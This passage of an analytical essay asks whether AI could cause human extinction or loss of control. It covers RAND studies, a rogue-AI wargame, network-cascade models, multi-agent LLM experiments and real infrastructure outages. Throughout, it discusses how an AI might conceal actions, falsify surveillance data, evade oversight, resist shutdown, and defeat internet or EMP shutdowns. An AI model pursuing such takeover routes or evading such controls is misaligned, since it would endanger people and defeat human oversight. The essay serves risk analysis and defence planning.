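From these cases the team identified four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity: the aim of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people and conceal its actions, and the ability to survive without human maintainers. Vermeer writes that an AI would fail if it lacked any one of them. He also thinks someone could plausibly create an AI that had all four, perhaps unintentionally.

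An AI on an isolated computer could aim to cause human extinction, and so could a person. RAND's report says that extinction would not be plausible in any of the three scenarios unless "an actor" deliberately sought it. A terrorist using AI would be such an actor. The requirement fits the paperclip maximiser less well, because an AI that only wanted the Earth's resources would not start out aiming to kill people, though it might adopt that aim if people got in its way.

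Digital connectivity matters most for controlling physical systems. An AI needs some kind of data link to operate chemical plants or drones directly. In the disease scenario, however, the team accepts human assistance in place of versatile robots, so an AI might only need to contact people. A government could also connect an AI only to its own launch system, which would create a dangerous link even in an otherwise poorly connected world.

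To persuade people, an AI needs a way to reach them, and a text conversation may be enough. Connectivity can make concealment either harder or easier. Satellites, sensors and disease surveillance make a stockpile of gas or an unusual outbreak easier to notice, but an AI with access to those systems could falsify their data. A less connected world would offer fewer opportunities to do this, but would also have fewer people watching. It is hard to say in general which effect would be larger.

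An AI that could survive without human maintainers, which is close to Cotra's idea of self-sufficient AI, would need some local way to direct repair robots, but not necessarily the public internet. Connectivity would help an AI control machines and reach people, but it is far from sufficient for extinction because it would not give the AI that aim or the robots it would need to survive afterwards. If human helpers can do the work of networked machines, RAND's study does not show that connectivity is necessary either.

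Losing control of AI is a different outcome from extinction, with different requirements. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI would have to get much better at planning independently over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios also notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, found today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. RAND's list of requirements for extinction also includes concealment and access to real-world systems, but adds the aim of causing extinction and independence from human workers. Humans could therefore lose control to an AI that doesn't meet all of RAND's requirements.

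### If an AI already had control

The Existential Risk Observatory's main objection is that RAND overlooked this order of events. Conquerors seldom try to kill everyone in the territory they want, because they only have to make resistance seem pointless. Its example is the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, or roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, before the country surrendered. In the discussion below the article, its author suggests that an AI that gained control in a similar way might have billions of years to kill everyone.

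A reader answered that losing control to an AI would not make nuclear weapons any better at killing everyone, and accused the Observatory of changing the question. RAND had deliberately limited its study to techniques that might cause extinction, so the reader thought a critic should start by proposing one that would work. The author replied that control does make killing easier, because a ruler can have people make weapons for an invented reason and then use the weapons against the whole population.

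The Dutch example has its own weakness, because Germany bombed Rotterdam during an invasion and already had an army in the country. An AI would need something to take the army's place. German rule also ended within five years, when the Allies liberated the Netherlands. An AI that ruled the whole world would have no outside enemy, but it could still lose power through rebellion, technical failure or conflict with other AIs. If its chance of losing power were 1 per cent a year, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. But it would have about a 74 per cent chance of lasting thirty years, which could be long enough to make people build the robots that would replace them.

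The Observatory has found a gap in the study. An AI in secure control could take over factories openly and wait for better robots, which would help it meet most of RAND's requirements. But control would not give it the aim of causing human extinction, and an AI that people could no longer threaten might have little reason to kill them.

### Why the requirements do not give a probability

Scenario studies are good at finding possible routes to a catastrophe and at identifying conditions that a simpler story leaves out. They are much less useful for estimating how likely the catastrophe is. Let A, B, C and D stand for RAND's four requirements. The probability that an AI meets all of them is

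P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C).

Suppose, for illustration, that each requirement has a 10 per cent chance of being met. The chance that an AI meets all four is one in 10,000 if they are independent, but could be as high as one in ten if a single advance in AI would meet all four. RAND's researchers identified the requirements but did not estimate these probabilities, so their study is compatible with either answer. The requirements are probably related, since an AI that is good at planning would be better at persuading people, controlling machines and designing robots.

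The choice of scenarios is another difficulty. A more detailed plan has more ways to fail, but an AI could choose a plan that nobody has described. The Observatory complains that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and warming. This is a fair criticism of any claim that extinction is unlikely overall, but less so of the study's findings on each method. Vermeer says that forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10 per cent, and that his team doubted whether such estimates help policymakers. His own conclusion that extinction would be "very hard" does not include a probability.

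### The Robot Insurgency exercise

In another project, RAND examined how a government might respond if AI agents had already spread out of control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise named Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. The 50 participants included 17 current or former US government officials; the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In each two-hour session, participants played the president's senior national security advisers.

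In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits American vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks arrive from around the world. The players do not know who is responsible. A week later in the story, they learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take control of factories. They do not communicate or explain their goals.

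In every run, the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They would treat an attack by China as an act of war and try to pre-empt further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. They wanted a broad coalition against terrorists, preferably with China in it. They wanted China's help immediately against a rogue AI, to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

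The players did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible. They wanted to strengthen the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A forum essay, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, likewise argues that defences able to stop a superintelligence that tried to do harm would also protect against a rogue state, company or other bad actor that controlled one.

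Attacks can be hard to attribute, which affects both the connectivity claim and the misuse claim. An attack over a network can look the same to its victims whether a person ordered it or an AI agent acted on its own. A mistaken response could do far more harm than the attack, because a war between the United States and China could kill many times more people than the 26 who die in the first turn. A terrorist group or an AI might provoke such a war by making its attack look Chinese. Investigators also may not always know whether an attack was misuse or unsanctioned action by an AI, which makes the two dangers harder to compare.

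Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that a single software update could one day put millions of robots under an enemy's control. The enemy could be a state, an organised group, an individual or a misaligned AI. In their assessment, an individual might cause one mass-casualty event and an organised group several, while a state could wage something closer to general war. Their worst scenarios involve either a state or an AI that can coordinate attacks on a similar scale. The danger therefore depends on how many robots an attacker can direct at once, as well as how many it can reach.

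They also describe how dependence on robots could slow recovery. After a major attack, society would need skilled people to restore essential services while engineers worked out whether the robots were safe. If robots had already taken over much of the repair work, there might not be enough people left with those skills.

The Robot Insurgency exercise cannot show how likely such an attack is, because its designers scripted the AI's success. It provides some evidence about preparedness, since several of the players had worked at senior levels of government. In all four runs, players doubted that the United States could shut down its computer-controlled machinery on a large scale. They did not know what to unplug first, so they relied on the government's general list of critical sectors. Some thought off switches would have to be physical parts of the machines, in case an attacker had compromised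 the software. In one run, players realised that a rogue AI would probably also have compromised the communications they needed to organise a response.

### Whether people could switch off the network

During the exercise, players suggested countermeasures ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer had heard similar ideas elsewhere and told Vox that people proposed wild options as though they were viable. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assessed three of these options: shutting down the global internet, damaging electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and using specialised AI against the rogue one.

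He assumed an extreme case in which the AI has spread or is about to spread around the world, threatens humanity and may be able to function without human maintainers. He considered only measures that could work globally and that the United States might carry out quickly and alone. This excluded smaller steps such as cutting power to a data centre or separating one network from another. His pessimism about the three options therefore does not apply to every way of disconnecting an AI.

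The internet has no central off switch and few, if any, points whose failure would bring it all down. To shut it down through the organisations that route its traffic, the United States would need to control many of them at once, including many abroad. Vermeer thinks cutting every physical connection in time would be impossible. More than 600 submarine cables are in service or planned, and satellites, private lines and connections within countries could carry traffic without them. A partial shutdown could cause severe disruption, but a capable AI might find other routes.

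Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. Its copies could keep running on the computers they had already reached, and people would have to find and remove them without using the internet to coordinate. Meanwhile, the shutdown could disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control, military operations and the control systems of power and water companies. The harm would depend on which services failed, how long they were down, and whether anyone had prepared.

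An electromagnetic pulse would be still more destructive. Nuclear weapons exploded in space would produce pulses that could damage electronics on the ground, but Vermeer estimates that a strong pulse across the contiguous United States alone would require roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Nobody could be sure of the effect without trying it. Buildings would partly shield the computers inside them, perhaps especially in large data centres, while the pulse could massively damage the public's electricity supply. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate.

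Vermeer argues that an electromagnetic pulse would make sense only if it hurt the AI's chances more than humanity's ability to survive and fight back. The same test applies to an internet shutdown, which would help the AI if hospitals, banks and power companies could not work without the internet but the AI could. The more society depends on networks, the less useful a shutdown is as a defence, even if it remains technically possible.

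Specialised AI might do less damage. One version would compete with the rogue AI for computing power, and another would try to remove it from the machines it had infected. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options but are still highly speculative. Defenders could give such an AI whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to steal its computing power piece by piece. But an AI independent enough to defeat a rogue one might also escape human control.

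Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not be effective against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide. He recommends that governments plan together before a crisis, so that they can take coordinated local action instead of relying on one drastic global measure. Above all, he wants them to prevent such a crisis.

His assessment gives good reason to doubt that people could switch off the network in an emergency. The claim that an AI catastrophe requires a connected world is therefore less reassuring, even if it is true. People might be unable to disconnect the world once the AI had spread, and a sudden disconnection could itself become a catastrophe.

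Disconnecting systems early and locally, such as when a water company takes its own pumps offline, is still much more promising, because nobody has to find every copy of the AI first. A global shutdown would usually be a poor choice against human attackers, since police can arrest them.

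## Mathematical models of failure in linked networks

The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise did not know what to unplug first. Network theory can help with that question, and with how far a failure would spread if nobody unplugged anything. It represents a system as nodes, which might be power stations, computers or people, and links, which join pairs of nodes. The average degree, written *k*, is the average number of links attached to a node, so if *k* is 4, a node has four neighbours on average.

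When some nodes fail, others are cut off from the rest. Researchers therefore look at the largest connected component, the biggest group of nodes that can all still reach one another. The review *Network resilience* (2020) describes the usual test of robustness as removing some fraction of the nodes and measuring how big this group remains. A telephone exchange that can reach only two neighbours counts as lost, even if it still has electricity. This simplification is reasonable for communications, but it works poorly for a hospital that can keep running on its own generator.

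### Random failures and attacks on hubs

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two kinds of computer-generated network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. One kind had its links placed at random, so most nodes had about four. The other grew one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to attach to nodes that already had many links. This produced a few hubs with a great many links, while most nodes had very few.

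The researchers then removed nodes and measured the average number of steps between those that remained. In the network with hubs, removing 5 per cent of the nodes at random did not change this average, because nearly all the nodes had few links. Removing the most connected 5 per cent doubled it, and removing about 18 per cent in this way broke the network into small pieces. In the random network, the choice of nodes hardly mattered, because they all had similar numbers of links.

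The same pattern appeared in a map of the internet from that time, which had 6,209 nodes. Removing 2.5 per cent of the nodes at random had no effect on the distances between those that remained, but removing the same number of hubs more than tripled them, and removing about 3 per cent broke the network into fragments. The internet has changed too much since then for these figures to apply today, but any network with a few dominant hubs should behave similarly.

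A storm or a worn-out part hits a hub only by chance, while an attacker can look for one. A network that has survived decades of random faults might therefore still be fragile under attack. The calculation is the same whether a criminal, a government or an AI agent chooses the targets, because it depends only on which nodes fail.

The attacker needs a good map of the network and a way to reach the hubs, and the model assumes both. It also assumes that every node is equally easy to knock out, although owners probably protect their most important sites better. AI could help with both the map and the break-in, whether the attacker is a person or a rogue agent.

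The two networks had the same average degree but reacted very differently to an attack, so we can't tell just by counting links whether the world is connected enough for a catastrophe. It also matters whether most traffic passes through a few places.

### Two networks that depend on each other

Power grids need communication networks for control, and those networks need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) gives a simple model of two such networks. Each node in network A has one partner in network B, and the two depend on each other. A node keeps working only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected component of its own network.

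Suppose both networks are random, with *k* = 4, and 40 per cent of the nodes in A fail. Their partners in B fail too. Some of the surviving nodes in A are cut off from the main group and stop working, which leaves 53 per cent of the original nodes. The partners of these newly failed nodes also stop. B has different links, so it breaks up differently, and 43 per cent are left. The damage then spreads back to A. The model's equations give 39, 36 and 34 per cent for the next rounds. After that the share falls by only a point or two each round until a quarter of the original nodes are left, and these all fail in about four rounds.

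A pair that lost slightly fewer nodes at the start would have survived. Let *p* be the fraction of nodes that survive the initial failure and *P* the fraction still working at the end. For a single random network,

P = p(1 − e^(−kP)).

A node works at the end if it survived the initial failure, which has probability *p*, and if at least one of its links leads to the largest component. The chance that none of them does is e^(−kP). In a fully interdependent pair, a node and its partner each need such a link, so the bracket appears twice:

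P = p(1 − e^(−kP))².

To find the threshold, write *x* for *kP* and rearrange:

kp = x / (1 − e^(−x))².

The right-hand side is very large when *x* is close to zero or very big, and it has a minimum in between. If *kp* is below that minimum, the only solution is P = 0, meaning that nothing works. Setting the derivative to zero gives e^x = 1 + 2x, so *x* is about 1.2564 and the minimum *kp* is 2.4554. The pair therefore survives only if *p* is at least 2.4554/*k*. At that threshold, a fraction 1.2564/*k* of the nodes still works.

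For a single network, the corresponding expression is x / (1 − e^(−x)). It falls steadily towards 1 as *x* approaches zero, with no minimum at any positive *x*. The threshold is therefore 1/*k*, and the working part shrinks gradually to nothing as losses bring the network to that threshold.

Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), in *Robustness of a Network of Networks*, showed that the same law holds for any number of fully interdependent random networks, with that number as the power of the bracket. For *k* = 4 it gives these results:

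| Interdependent networks | Initial loss that destroys them | Share still working just before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | Almost none |
| 2 | 39% | 31% |
| 3 | 23% | 48% |
| 5 | 4% | 67% |

With six networks, the failure of a single node would be enough to cause collapse. A pair of networks also collapses very abruptly. If 38 per cent of the nodes fail at the start, about 37 per cent are still working at the end, but if 39 per cent fail, none are. These figures are for extremely large networks, and in smaller ones the threshold varies by chance.

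An abrupt collapse is dangerous because operators may get little warning from the size of earlier failures. If small losses go unrepaired, a system can move close to its threshold while most of it still works. This is one way the gradual build-up in Kasirzadeh's scenario could end suddenly. But Buldyrev and colleagues found that a cascade takes more rounds the closer the initial loss is to the threshold, so operators might have time to step in if a round takes hours rather than milliseconds.

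Hubs help protect a single network from random failures, but they are less useful when two networks depend on each other. A hub in one network may depend on a node in the other that has only one or two links, and the hub fails when that node is cut off. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, for the same average degree, interdependent networks with hubs were more vulnerable to random failure than those whose nodes had similar numbers of links. Such a system could be fragile even if nobody attacked it.

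All these results assume that every node depends on the other network, which isn't true of real power and communication systems. In *Interdependent networks*, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) found that the collapse becomes gradual when few enough nodes depend on the other network. If every node in network B depends on network A, the collapse is abrupt only when more than about 21 per cent of the nodes in A depend on B. Backup batteries at enough sites might therefore turn a sudden collapse into a slower decline.

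Geography may make this less reassuring. Power lines and cables mostly join places that are near each other, whereas random links can span any distance. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (Bashan, Berezin and colleagues, 2012) examines square grids in which nodes link only to their neighbours. Two such grids collapsed abruptly at any level of dependence above zero. A single grid held until it had lost about 41 per cent of its nodes, and a fully dependent pair only until it had lost about 17 per cent. Real infrastructure lies between a random network and a square grid, so it is hard to say how much partial dependence would help.

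### When more links make a system safer

In the models so far, a link between two networks only spreads failure, but real links between power grids also let one grid help another. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) studied both effects with a sandpile model in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*. Each node can hold a limited load, and a node with too much passes one unit to each neighbour. The neighbours may then overflow too, so one extra unit of load sometimes sets off a huge cascade.

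In simulations of two networks of 2,000 nodes, raising the share of nodes with a link to the other network from 0.1 per cent to about 7.5 per cent reduced the chance of a cascade covering more than half of one network by about 70 per cent. The neighbouring network absorbed load that would otherwise have spread within the first. Beyond about 7.5 per cent, large cascades became more common again, because more failures spread in from the neighbouring network and the diverted load could return.

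The best number of links also depends on which network's losses are being reduced. Adding links made the largest cascades across both networks somewhat bigger, even when it made each network safer considered separately. This happened mostly because each new link let the system carry more load. The effect nearly vanished when the researchers redirected existing links instead of adding new ones. Links also made small cascades more frequent. When one network had greater capacity than the other, the weaker one did best with about 5 per cent of its nodes linked and the stronger one with about 30 per cent. Owners who consider only their own grids may therefore disagree about how many links to build.

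Brummitt and colleagues also ran the model on maps of two real power grids in the southeastern United States, which share eight connections. The largest cascades within one grid became smaller as the number of connections rose from zero to eight and then to sixteen. However, the model treats electricity like grains of sand, which is not how it moves in a real grid.

When part of a power grid fails, the current takes other routes and can overload them, so the next failure may be hundreds of miles away. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, compared measures based only on a map of the grid's connections with the size of the blackouts, and concluded that relying on the map alone can be misleading.

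Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, added a simplified version of the physics to a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid. They connected some or all of the nodes to a communication network, which a control centre used to spot overloaded lines and reduce supply or demand before the lines failed. Then they disabled 5 per cent of the nodes at random.

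The result depended on what happened when part of either network failed. Every increase in coupling made the grid more robust if the communication equipment had reliable batteries, and also if a local blackout sometimes took the equipment down. In a third version, generators and customers lost power as soon as their communication link failed, and more coupling made the grid less robust. Korkali and colleagues consider this version unrealistic, because engineers normally design grids to avoid such failures. In a model based only on the map, run for comparison, no coupling at all was best.

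This result supports the distinction between connectivity and dependence. The grid with batteries becomes safer when it gains connections without depending on them, while the grid in the third version comes to depend on its new connections and becomes more dangerous. Connectivity therefore doesn't always make a catastrophe easier, because some connections prevent disasters.

The qualification is stronger for accidents than for attacks. Korkali and colleagues tested random failures, and in their model the control centre always acted to limit the damage. A hostile person or AI that took over the control centre could use the same links to overload lines. Batteries would not prevent this, since the communication network would still be working.

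### Cascades among AI systems

Putting AI into infrastructure adds a new kind of node to the network, and sometimes a new loop of dependence. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) apply the work on interdependent networks to AI and imagine it controlling the water supply that cools the data centres on which it runs. A fault in the AI could then damage its own cooling, and the failure could spread to everything else that used the same data centres. They also note that many products share a few foundation models, large general-purpose models that companies adapt to particular jobs. A defect in one model could therefore cause a common-mode failure across all the products built on it.

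They treat interconnectedness as a central factor in the risk and think that AI in closed environments probably poses a less severe one. They also use the mathematics of spread to argue for early regulation, saying that the downsides of acting early tend to add up steadily, while the harm from waiting can multiply as a failure spreads. They argue all this by analogy and do not fit a model to an actual AI system. Their claim that more interconnectedness means more vulnerability also looks too general, given what Brummitt and Korkali found, though it is probably right where AI systems pass on faults and cannot correct them.

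Several papers from 2026 study cascades among AI agents directly. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) argues that tests of a single large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, can miss effects that appear when each model's decision becomes an input for others. Early choices can then reinforce themselves, so small initial differences lead to very different results.

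*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) found that tests of one agent can predict the behaviour of a group, but only if the tests reproduce the agent's surroundings. The study used networks of 1,000 agents, all running the same small model, and told each agent how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post. If 2 of 10 accounts had shared the post, the agent had at most a 1 per cent chance of sharing it. If 20 of 100 had, the same proportion, the chance was between 20 and 94 per cent, depending on the post.

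How widely a post spread depended on its content as well as the network. On a network with hubs, between about 6 and 15 per cent of the agents had to start sharing a post before it reached half of them. On a sparse network, a post about gun rights spread from 1.6 per cent of the agents to 73 per cent, while the other three posts spread only gradually. Knowing which agents were connected would therefore not have been enough to predict a cascade. The agents had no memory and were told to maximise engagement, and sharing a post is a much smaller step than attacking a power station.

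An attacker may not need to break anything if a few agents can change what the others do. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents that met in pairs and scored points for choosing the same word. They derived the agents' behaviour from four language models. Once all the agents had settled on one word, the researchers replaced some with agents that always chose the other word, and looked for the smallest number of replacements that would change the whole group's choice at least half the time.

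On the network with the largest hubs, the median was 3 per cent of the agents if the committed ones occupied the hubs, 16 per cent if they were placed at random, and 35 per cent if they were the agents with the fewest links. This is much like Albert, Jeong and Barabási's result, except that the hubs spread a new behaviour instead of failing. The numbers would be the same whether the committed agents belonged to a person or were copies of a rogue AI.

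For most of the models, a group was harder to tip when any agent could meet any other than when the agents were on a network. Cutting links between agents might therefore make a group easier to take over, if the cuts leave a few agents at the centre. But an agent loses nothing by choosing one word over another, and these experiments do not show that agents would give up a safety rule as easily.

Links between agents can also help them catch mistakes. If each of an agent's contacts is independently right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right about 78 per cent of the time and a majority of nine about 90 per cent. But more contacts give a false claim more ways to spread. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) combines the two effects and finds that in some kinds of network, no number of links both makes the group reliable enough and stops false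 claims from spreading. Whether extra links speed up the spread depends partly on whether agents send more messages when they have more contacts. The trade-off is still mostly theoretical, because the paper tests reliability and spread separately and its experiments are small.

### What the models leave out

During a real failure, operators can do more than most of these models allow, such as disconnecting a region, starting backup generators, switching to manual control or sending a repair crew. Korkali's model is an exception because it includes a control centre, but the centre only adjusts supply and demand. In Buldyrev's model, a failed node stays failed, so the model treats a blackout that ends the next morning the same as a permanent one. In the sandpile model, an overloaded node can take new load straight away, so nothing needs repair. The thresholds therefore give some information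 about how a catastrophe might begin, but very little about whether civilisation would recover.

The infrastructure models also describe destruction better than takeover, because an AI that wanted lasting control would need the networks to keep working. The experiments with committed agents are closer to a takeover, since the network keeps working while its behaviour changes, but so far they involve only words.

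The main limit of models of spread is that they do not explain who starts the failure. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that an initiating failure and its propagation each need their own explanation. If 39 per cent of the nodes fail in Buldyrev's model, the pair of networks collapses whether the cause was a storm, a gang or an AI agent. Comparing misuse with AI acting on its own would also require knowing how often each causes serious initial failures and how good each is at finding hubs. The mathematics provides neither, but it does show that an attacker who can choose the targets may need far fewer of them.

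## Outages and attacks on infrastructure

Most of these models leave out repairs and manual work, so real failures are better evidence of what happens after something breaks. Three accidents and three deliberate attacks are especially well documented. In each, a system that many others relied on stopped working, and people had to manage without it.

### Accidents

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that used its software. The update called for 21 pieces of input, but the program supplied only 20. Trying to read the missing one crashed the software, and Windows with it. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had hit 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate, which was less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. This was a common-mode failure, in which the machines all failed from the same cause and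 none passed the fault to another.

The faulty file went out over the network in little more than an hour, but the repair took most of a week. Computers that couldn't start couldn't download a correction, so in many cases somebody had to go to the machine and delete the file. Delta Air Lines said its staff reset 40,000 servers by hand, and it cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days. Many family doctors in England lost their records system and went back to paper notes and handwritten prescriptions. CrowdStrike reported on 25 July that over 97 per cent of its Windows installations were online again.

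The failure of Amazon's cloud service on the night of 19 October 2025 was closer to a cascade. Thousands of companies rent computing from Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia, where many of Amazon's own services rely on a database called DynamoDB. Programs find the database through an entry in the internet's address system. According to Amazon, two copies of the program that maintained this entry got out of sync. One replaced a new version of the entry with an old one, and the other then deleted the old version during a routine clean-up, which left the entry blank. Engineers corrected it by hand after just under three hours.

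The outage continued because a system that manages the rented servers had meanwhile lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect them all at once and fell too far behind to catch up, so engineers had to hold back new requests and restart parts of it. Full recovery took more than fourteen hours. The outage tracker Downdetector received over 17 million user reports involving about 3,500 companies.

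The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 affected more than 50 million people. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors. The voltage in the Spanish grid was already rising when generators in the south-west began to disconnect. Some had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more generators disconnected to avoid damage. According to the timeline in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the grid lost about 2,000 megawatts of generation in three steps between 12:32:57 and 12:33:17. Four seconds later, the lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

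When a grid has too little power, its usual emergency defence is to cut off some customers automatically. The Spanish and Portuguese grids did this, but it could not stop a collapse that began with too much voltage. Spain had equipment for lowering the voltage, but staff had to switch it on by hand, and about 42 per cent of that equipment's capacity was still unconnected at the start of the last minute before the collapse.

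The blackout grounded flights, stopped trains, disrupted mobile phones and shut down cash machines (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Several people died, including three members of a family in Galicia who apparently inhaled fumes from a home generator. To restart the grid, operators used power stations that can start without outside electricity and built small working grids, or "islands", around them. Power Peak Digest reported eight such islands in Spain by 15:30, although some early attempts had failed. ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain*, a notice from the EU's energy regulator, also attributes the recovery to hydroelectric plants and the links with France and Morocco. Portugal's transmission grid was working again soon after midnight. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish operator, reported that it had restored 99.95 per cent of demand by seven the next morning.

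### Attacks by people

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. They had been inside the companies' office networks for months, after employees opened infected email attachments. With stolen passwords, they used the companies' own remote-access connections to reach the control systems and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. To slow the recovery, they wiped computers, ruined the devices that carried commands to the substations, and flooded telephone lines so that customers could not report faults. The companies sent crews to close the breakers by hand and restored power within six hours, but the control systems took months to repair.

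NotPetya was a program that looked like ransomware but destroyed data. In June 2017 its makers hid it in an update to accounting software used by most firms doing business in Ukraine. It spread through each company's internal network by itself, partly with stolen passwords, and reached multinational firms through their Ukrainian offices. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

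After the NotPetya attack, the shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, which took ten days. Its chairman said that volumes fell by only 20 per cent in that time because employees handled the rest manually. Maersk also nearly lost the records its network used to identify users. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired that the only surviving copy was on a computer in Ghana that a local power cut had disconnected before the attack.

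The third attack was on American water systems in July 2026. It targeted programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. The Hacker News (2026) reported that attackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July. The main official account of the wider campaign, the FBI and Environmental Protection Agency's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), is a public notice of 30 July that reports at least seven affected states. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) puts the number of systems hit that month at over 100, roughly 0.2 per cent of the country's 50,000 or so community water systems.

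The attackers reached the controllers over the internet and changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, so operators could not monitor or control the equipment. Utilities reported flooding to the FBI, as well as a loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater into the pipes. CISA (2026), the federal cybersecurity agency, reported that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

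In Braham, Minnesota, the water plant went offline and the city asked residents to use less water. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* describes how staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) puts what seems to be the same outage at a few hours. Nobody lost their supply, because the water tower usually holds enough for two days. Plymouth found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, disconnected them from the mobile network and ran the sites by hand. State officials said the safety of Minnesota's drinking water was not affected, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems*.

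The FBI and EPA notice does not name an attacker. US intelligence agencies think Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks, according to officials quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). Two hacking groups with links to Iran have claimed responsibility.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | What carried the damage | What people did by hand | Time to recover |
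| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | One supplier's automatic update | Repaired machines, used paper records | Most of a week |
| Amazon's cloud, 2025 | One database that other services relied on | Corrected an address, restarted systems | Over 14 hours |
| Iberian grid, 2025 | The shared power grid | Restarted power stations in separate islands | About 18 hours |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | The companies' remote-access links | Closed breakers at substations | Up to 6 hours |
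| NotPetya, 2017 | Accounting software, then internal networks | Handled most of Maersk's cargo | 10 days at Maersk |
| US water systems, 2026 | Internet-facing controllers with similar set-ups | Ran pumps and towers on site | 90 minutes to a few hours at Braham, longer elsewhere |

In the CrowdStrike, Amazon and NotPetya cases, the damage spread through a single supplier or service. The water attacks fit this pattern less clearly, because no town's failure caused another's. But the FBI and EPA noticed that contractors had given several victims similar networks, which may have let the attackers repeat a method that worked. Schneier's term "class break" fits this well. In Ukraine the attackers had to break into each company separately, which may be one reason they cut off power to so few people.

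Manual work shortened all six failures but prevented none. Ukrainian crews could close the breakers because the substations still had manual controls, and the FBI and EPA list the ability to switch to manual operation as one of the factors that determined how badly each water utility was affected. In Spain, reliance on manual switching helped cause the failure, because the voltage rose faster than people could react. Automatic protection is therefore better in the first few seconds of a failure, and people are more useful in the hours afterwards.

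The harm stayed far below catastrophe in every case. The Iberian blackout affected under 1 per cent of the world's people, for less than a day. NotPetya's $10 billion in damage was about one part in eight thousand of the world's economic output that year. In all six cases, unaffected places could also send power, parts, staff or clean software. A failure that reached most countries at once would leave much less help available.

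### An attacker who comes back

Accidents do not try to prevent repairs, so they may make recovery look easier than it would be under attack. Suppose that a service takes R hours to restore and that the attacker brings it down again U hours after each recovery. The share of time it is out of action is then

R / (R + U).

If power takes six hours to restore, as in the worst-hit parts of Ukraine, one attack a year keeps it off for less than 0.1 per cent of the time. An attacker who strikes again a day after each recovery keeps it off for 20 per cent of the time, and one who strikes again after two hours keeps it off for 75 per cent. Attacks that do little harm individually could therefore destroy a service if they came often enough.

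The formula assumes that the attacker can get back in. When Plymouth took its controllers off the mobile network, it restored the service and closed the route the attackers had used. They would have needed another way in, and finding one might take days or be impossible. Manual operation therefore reduces R and increases U, as long as staff can keep it up.

The attackers returned to Ukraine's grid in December 2016 and blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. The security firm Dragos later concluded that they had also tried to disable the relays that protect equipment, so that crews restoring power by hand might damage it. That part of the attack failed. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over the two grid attacks and NotPetya. In October 2022 hackers whom the security firm Mandiant linked to the same service caused another outage in Ukraine, during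 a wave of missile strikes.

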